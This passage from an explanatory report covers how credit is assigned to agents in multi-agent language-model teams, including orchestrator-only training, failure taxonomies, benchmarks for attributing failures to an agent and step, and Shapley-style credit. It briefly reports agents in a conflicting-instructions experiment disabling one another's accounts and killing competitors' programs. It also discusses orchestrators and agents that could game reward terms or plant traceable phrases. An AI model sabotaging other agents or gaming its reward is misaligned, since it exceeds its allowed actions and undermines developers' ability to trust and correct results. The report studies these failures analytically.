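| Dr. MAMR | The team's score and influence on the next message | Predictions with messages hidden | Influence usually reflects a useful contribution |
| C3 | Scores of replayed conversations | Later messages and new scores | The record contains everything relevant |
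| COSAC | A model fitted to past scores | Later messages, but no new scores | The model captures the important interactions |
| CCPO | The result with one agent removed | An extra answer and its score | The team can still produce an answer |
| SEPO | The team's score and the agents' ratings | The ratings | Ratings reflect contributions |
| AT-GRPO | An immediate test of each message | A test of every alternative | Early results predict the final one |

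More specific credit isn't always better. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) studied a single agent that made a series of tool calls and received a score based on the final state of a database or file system. Giving every turn equal credit worked better than concentrating credit on turns that showed visible progress. In 98% of real runs, the only visible progress came in one turn, when the agent wrote its final changes, so the targeted method ignored the earlier work that made those changes possible. A team could have the same problem if the test could detect only the last agent's contribution.

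### Training only the orchestrator

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, avoided dividing credit among its agents by training only one of them. Its model Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, can act as an orchestrator, which breaks a task into parts and creates subagents to work on them at the same time. The technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), explains that the company froze the subagents during training because of "credit assignment ambiguity" and unstable learning. Whether the final answer is correct doesn't show how well each subagent did.

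Freezing the subagents makes their replies part of the orchestrator's environment, like search results or a program's output. Because the subagents aren't learning, the way they respond doesn't change during training. The trainer still has to work out which of the orchestrator's decisions helped, but no longer has to divide credit between the orchestrator and the subagents.

The orchestrator's reward has three terms:

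r = λ₁·r_parallel + λ₂·r_finish + r_perf

The first term rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, because it otherwise tends to end up doing all the work alone, which Moonshot calls "serial collapse". But an orchestrator could earn this reward by creating many pointless subagents, so the second term rewards the share of subtasks that the subagents finish. The last term, r_perf, scores the final result.

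Neither of the first two terms is aligned with the final result, because an orchestrator could earn both by setting many easy, useless subtasks. Moonshot reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so that by the end only the final result counts. The bonuses help the orchestrator discover parallel work. Once they are gone, it has a reason to keep using parallel work only where this improves the result or saves time.

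Moonshot measures time in "critical steps". For each stage, it adds the orchestrator's steps to those of the slowest subagent. Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to create three subagents, which need 10, 12 and 30 steps. The stage counts as 31 critical steps. Creating a fourth subagent for an unrelated job wouldn't lower the count, but splitting the longest job into two 15-step halves would cut it to 16.

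In broad search tasks, the technical report found that the system worked up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent and raised a measure of accuracy from 72.8% to 79.0%. Running more subagents at once doesn't always save more time, though. When *SwarmBench* (2026) compared several models as orchestrators, Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran slightly fewer and saved at least as much time. *SwarmBench* attributes such differences to how well the orchestrator avoids repeated work and unnecessary waiting.

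Frozen subagents can't learn to work better with the orchestrator or with one another. If a subagent often leaves out its sources, the orchestrator can learn to ask for them or check the reply, but training won't make the subagent more reliable. Like the agents in the climbing game, the team may also miss improvements that require both sides to change at once.

Moonshot still describes this approach in public material about its later models. Its help page, *Agent Swarm*, describes a system that runs on Kimi K3 with up to 300 subagents, and summarizes the method as "Freeze the Players, Train Only the Coach". The company released K3's weights and a 47-page technical report in July 2026, but did not publish all of the training data, reward models and training pipeline, according to 许 (2026), *一百万Token之外，Kimi K3开始学习“暂停”*. It introduced a further-trained version of K3 in October, according to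 Franzen (2026), *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*.

The May 2026 survey of orchestration methods found that Kimi was the only industrial system it covered whose developer had publicly described training an orchestrator with reinforcement learning. Other laboratories may use similar methods without publishing them.

### From ten decisions to hundreds

Most experiments on separate credit used very small teams. Liu et al., Zhang et al., Chen et al. and Li et al. each trained two language-model agents together, and Deshmukh et al. trained four. Moonshot runs hundreds of subagents but trains only the orchestrator.

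Chen and colleagues also measured how reliable C3's credit was in longer conversations, without training the agents. They split the continuations of each message in half and checked whether the alternatives ranked in the same order in both halves. The table gives the correlation for the first message in each team.

| Team | Correlation between the two halves |
|---|---|
| Chain of 2 agents | 0.64 |
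| Chain of 3 agents | 0.16 |
| Exchange of 4 turns | 0.46 |
| 4 agents, two of them working in parallel | 0.28 |
| Chain of 5 agents | 0.15 |
| Chain of 10 agents | 0.01 |

With ten agents, the ranking was almost random, mainly because the real differences between the alternatives had become about 25 times smaller. The noise had also roughly doubled. To match the reliability of the two-agent chain, the method would need roughly 200 continuations of each alternative instead of four. The extra computation may not always be worthwhile, because if the first message barely affects the result, giving it the wrong credit does little harm on that task.

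The number of messages needed to replay a conversation depends on how many agents act after the decision being tested. The table shows how many messages the agents would have to write to test two alternatives at every decision, if each alternative is continued once and nothing is shared between replays.

| Team | Messages in one ordinary run | Messages for the replays |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of 2 | 2 | 6 |
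| Chain of 10 | 10 | 110 |
| Chain of 300 | 300 | 90,300 |
| 300 parallel subagents and one final summary | 301 | 1,202 |

The parallel team needs much less computation because changing one subagent's report requires only a new report and a new summary. The other subagents never read that report, so their own reports can stay the same.

But one report among 300 may hardly change the final score. Suppose a better report raises the chance of a correct answer from 50% to 51%. To detect this difference at two standard errors, a trainer would need about 20,000 continuations from each version of the report. The effect could be much easier to detect if the score counted how many items the team found, not just whether the whole answer was correct.

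Hundreds of subagents that share one model might also learn a common skill, such as citing sources, from one another's experience. Shared experience would help much less if each subagent had to learn a different job.

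## Do working teams of AI agents show these failures, and can the cause be traced?

Working teams of language models also duplicate, block and undo one another's efforts, but rewards are usually not the cause. Developers finish training the models before the team starts, so the agents do not learn from the job, and they often share one goal written in plain language. If two agents run the same search, the instructions may not have divided the work, or the habit may come from earlier training. A developer can often tell which by rewriting the instructions and checking whether the failure goes away.

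### Vague tasks and duplicated searches

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a tool from 2025 in which a lead agent plans a search and sends subagents to work on parts of it at the same time. In early versions, the lead agent gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the 2021 shortage of car chips, while two others both investigated the supply chains of 2025. The second of those two added little, as with the two survey robots at site A.

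The engineers addressed these failures by instructing the lead agent to give every subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on sources and clear limits to its task. They also wrote rules about team size, because early lead agents had sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple query. Anthropic gives examples of these failures rather than counts, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

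On Anthropic's internal research test, a team of Claude models outperformed a single agent by 90.2%. But Anthropic's teams typically used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, while single agents used about four times as many. In an analysis of a different search test, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the team's advantage may therefore have come from using more tokens rather than from dividing the work well.

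*SwarmBench* used a language model to grade how well orchestrators split tasks, assigned them to subagents and merged the results. Merging consistently got the lowest grades.

### Eighty agents and one program

A shared program is harder to divide than a search, because one agent's change can break another's. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all shared a forum and a code repository. Agents submitted proposed changes to the game, which took effect only when somebody merged them into the main version.

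Teams of 80 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 submitted 876 and 980 changes respectively, but merged few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. The merged share also fell steeply as these teams grew. Teams running two newer models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, merged most of their changes, but largely by avoiding shared files, since the typical agent wrote nearly all the code in the files it worked on. Only Sonnet 5 agents merged most of their changes while working more often in shared files.

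The researchers also tried assigning roles and appointing one agent as a chief executive to give out the work, but neither made much difference. Results varied far more between models than between instructions, which suggests that the conflicts came mainly from the models' habits. The experiment does not show which part of their training produced those habits.

Every team's game was bad, even when the merge rate was high. The interfaces were confusing, and the games ran too fast for any human player to follow. An agent that edits only its own files can get all its changes merged without improving the game, so a reward for merged changes would have the same weakness as the local rewards in the token experiments.

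Copies of one model also tend to make the same choice at the same moment. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate lines of work the same name. In another test, agents submitting jobs to a system with limited capacity sent requests up to 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. This resembles the collapse of the shared radio channel, but nobody had trained these agents with a reward for the number of their own jobs accepted.

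### What 266 bugs against 21 shows

Anthropic also compared coordinated agents with independent ones in a search for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The 45 coordinated agents shared a forum, reviewed one another's findings and chose where to look. The independent agents each searched an assigned part of the code. With Mythos Preview, the coordinated agents found 266 flaws and the independent ones found 21, but coordination was not the only difference between the two groups.

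| | Coordinated agents | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |
| Flaws per million tokens, core code only | about 5 | 3.2 |

The last row counts only flaws in the core directories, where the independent agents had to look. About half of the flaws the coordinated agents found were elsewhere. The coordinated agents' lead of nearly 13 to 1 shrinks to about 3 to 1 after adjusting for tokens, and to 1.5 to 1 after also adjusting for scope. Anthropic calls the results on this last measure comparable. That measure is somewhat unfair to the coordinated agents, because it still counts the tokens they used outside the core code.

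The two groups had only 12 finds in common, so each method found flaws that the other missed. The coordinated agents also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Measuring what communication added would require a third group with the same 27 million tokens and the same freedom to look anywhere, but no forum.

### Conflicting orders and unshared facts

Some teams fail because their members have different goals. The same researchers asked three copies of a model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, without mentioning the others. The agents soon assumed somebody was sabotaging them. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs.

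No measure of individual contribution could have fixed this, because no outcome could satisfy all three instructions. The choice of model still affected how the conflict ended. Of 120 runs with Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

Agents that share a goal can still fail by not telling each other what they know. In another experiment, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had private facts that together favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups of Mythos 5 agents did so about 85% of the time, and groups of other models only 17% to 36% of the time.

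### How common is each kind of failure?

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) tried to count such failures. Six experts studied seven popular systems on more than 200 tasks and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups. The researchers later extended the count to 1,642 recorded runs. The table gives each group's share of all the failures. The earlier figures are as reported in *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

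| Group | Example | Earlier count | Larger count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and system design | An agent repeats a finished step | 42% | 44% |
| Misalignment between agents | An agent guesses instead of asking | 37% | 32% |
| Checking the result | The team stops without testing its answer | 21% | 24% |

"Misalignment" here means poor communication or mismatched behaviour, not a faulty reward. The most common single failure was repeating a step, which made up about a sixth of the total. Cemri and colleagues also improved some teams by changing the agents' roles or workflow while keeping the same model, so at least part of the problem lay in the teams' design.

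The two counts agree closely, but they come from the same researchers and the same seven systems. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) found a different mix of failures in teams whose agents keep private information and act for different people. Repeated steps, lost conversation history and unexpected restarts did not arise as team failures there, because each agent kept its own record of events.

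Withheld information made up less than 2% of the failures in both of Cemri and colleagues' counts, but it caused most groups to fail in Anthropic's hiring test. The tasks differed, and what an agent leaves out may also be harder to notice in a transcript than what it says.

### Who made the decisive mistake?

A developer can learn from counts like these what usually goes wrong, but repairing a particular team requires knowing which agent failed and when. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark called Who&When to test whether language models can identify both. It contains 184 labelled failures from 127 teams. An algorithm assembled most of these teams, each for a single question. The longest records come from Magentic-One, a team that engineers designed by hand.

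The label marks a decisive error, meaning a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest counts. Three experts read the records and identified the agent mainly responsible, the step at which it made the error, and the reason. This took them 84 hours in total. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and discussed these until they agreed.

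The definition leaves more to judgement than it seems to, because it keeps every step before the corrected one but also adjusts the later steps "to ensure correctness". Suppose a planner makes a harmless slip at step 2 and a coder makes a fatal one at step 8. If correcting the planner's slip also means correcting everything after it, the team succeeds and the planner is blamed. The planner would be cleared if the coder behaved as usual after the correction, because the team would still fail. The experts could avoid blaming the planner in such cases only by deciding for themselves which mistake mattered most.

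Some failures cannot be blamed on a single agent or step. When both survey robots go to site A, sending either one to B would raise G, and since they chose at the same moment, neither mistake came first. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that one failed run can have several valid explanations that name different steps and agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also describes "diffuse causation", in which many individually reasonable actions combine to cause harm. Better records would not help in that case, because there is no decisive step to find.

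People disagree about ordinary cases too. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators first worked independently. Their agreement was 0.72 on which agent caused the failure and 0.64 on which step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that language models also disagreed with one another about the cause of the same failure.

### From 14% to about half

In the first tests on Who&When, GPT-4o named the right agent 53.5% of the time when it read the whole record at once. It found the right step most often when it read one step at a time, but still only 14.2% of the time. When it read the whole record at once, it found the right step less often than random guessing would. On the longest records, of 93 to 130 steps, every method came close to 0%.

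*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with current models. For each column, the GPT-4o row shows the result of the better reading method, averaged over tests with and without the correct answer to the original question.

| | Agent, short records | Step, short records | Agent, long records | Step, long records |
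|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29% | 19% | 12% | 4% |
| GPT-4o (2025) | 53% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The newer percentages are consistent with a test on only 63 short and 28 long records, so a single long record would change the score on long records by 3.6 points. Zheng and colleagues stress that finding the step remains difficult. Current models are more than twice as accurate at it as GPT-4o, but they still miss the step about half the time in short records and more often in long ones.

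The models' internal activity may contain information that is missing from their answers. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of a small model, Qwen 7B, as the model read the short records. The classifier found the right step 48% of the time, while the model's answers were right at most 14% of the time.

Specialised training also helps. Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *ASCon*, trained a model on labelled failures from another benchmark, and it identified the agent at fault 81% of the time and the step 63% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which received only a prompt, scored 54% and 33% on the same benchmark. A developer who wants to do the same needs labelled failures, which are difficult to produce.

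### Two agents who find the same fact

Attribution methods can disagree even when they are applied correctly, because they measure different things. Suppose two agents search separately for a fact, and both find it. A program passes on their answer if they agree and picks one of the two at random if they don't. The team scores 1 for the right fact and 0 otherwise. On average, each agent reports the right fact 60% of the time and a wrong one otherwise.

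| Question about either agent | Calculation | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| What would the team lose without this agent? | 1 − 1 | 0 |
| How much better was this message than the agent's usual one? | 1 − (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5) | 0.2 |
| What does the agent add, averaged over the orders of joining? | (1 + 0) / 2 | 0.5 |

Without one agent, the program would pass on the other's report, so the loss is 0. Replacing the agent's message is riskier than removing it, because a wrong report could mislead the program, so the correct report it actually sent earns some credit. C3 makes this kind of comparison. The third row gives the Shapley value, which also counts the situation in which the agent joins first and supplies the fact alone.

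*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) describes a way to estimate such credit without running the team again. A language model traces every scored statement in the final answer back to the messages that support it. The method then determines which sets of agents would have been sufficient and calculates Shapley values from those sets. If either of two agents could have supplied a fact, each gets half the credit.

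The result depends on whether the model detects both sources. In one medical case, the team earned points for saying that a patient's ulcers might indicate leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease. One agent said they might, and another gave leishmaniasis as a definite diagnosis. The model counted only the first statement, so the second agent got no credit, although either statement alone would have earned the points.

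On 50 medical questions, the traced credits had a rank correlation of 0.81 with exact Shapley values, compared with 0.58 for removing one agent at a time. They also needed a seventh of the model calls. The test suited the method because the agents worked separately. Jiang and colleagues also left out scoring criteria on which the grading model gave contradictory judgments. In 15 of the cases examined more closely, it gave contradictory judgments on 22% of the criteria for at least one combination of agents.

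### The scores depend on the change being tested

*Agents That Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of scoring each agent's importance on the same teams: removing the agent, asking a language model to imagine its removal, changing the agent's underlying model, and improving its prompt. Removal assigned most of the importance to orchestrators, because a team often cannot run without one. Changing the model or prompt, which leaves the orchestrator in place, spread the scores more evenly across the team.

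Imagined removal, in which a language model predicts how the team would do without a given agent, took little compute but was unreliable. On a planning task, the model's predictions were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because it predicted success when the remaining agents actually failed. A stronger model did not consistently predict better.

For many teams, testing one agent at a time ranked the agents much as the Shapley value did and used between a twelfth and a half as many tokens. The rankings diverged on WorkBench, a set of office tasks where the team had two agents with the same role. Most agents scored close to zero when tested one at a time, although they were useful in smaller teams.

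### Debugging, pruning and rewarding

For debugging, scores are most dependable when a developer combines them across many failures. GPT-4o often picked the wrong step, but it correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the most frequent cause of Magentic-One's failures. The developer may still repair the wrong thing. The earliest mistake may be a planner's, while adding a missing check later on would be easier and would catch other errors too.

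An agent's score should also measure the effect of the planned repair. When Lu and colleagues selected one agent whose prompt to improve, selecting by the measured effect of better prompts led to 48.0% success, while selecting by the effect of removing the agent led to 44.2%. The removal score may have done worse because an agent can be essential to the team and already have a good prompt.

Removing agents from a team can save money and sometimes improves the results. On WorkBench, dropping the agent whose removal looked most promising raised success by 3.5 percentage points and cut token use by 26.5%. On a harder search task, even the first removal lowered the score. Removal is especially risky when agents are redundant. If two agents find the same fact, each gets a credit score of 0, but a developer who removes both loses the fact. Jiang and colleagues found a related risk in agents that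 contribute little content but control a vital step, where a fault can make the whole team fail.

Removing agents to improve one objective may also damage another. In a medical team that Lu and colleagues examined, the agents that helped most with diagnosis were often not the ones that helped with ethical questions. Removing agents on the basis of their ethics scores lowered diagnostic accuracy by 4.6 points, whereas giving three agents a different model raised the ethics score by 4 points without reducing diagnostic accuracy.

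Using the scores as rewards brings back the alignment problem. As with the two survey robots, removal credit would give one agent a reason to look for something new, while Shapley credit could keep both on the same fact. Equal credit could teach the agents to keep duplicating work, even though it may seem fairer to a developer reviewing a finished job.

Training agents on credit scores can also teach them to exploit the scoring method. If a language model awards credit by tracing phrases in the final answer, an agent may learn to plant phrases that are easy to trace, whether or not they improve the answer. Using the scores only for debugging does not create this incentive, because the agents never learn from them.
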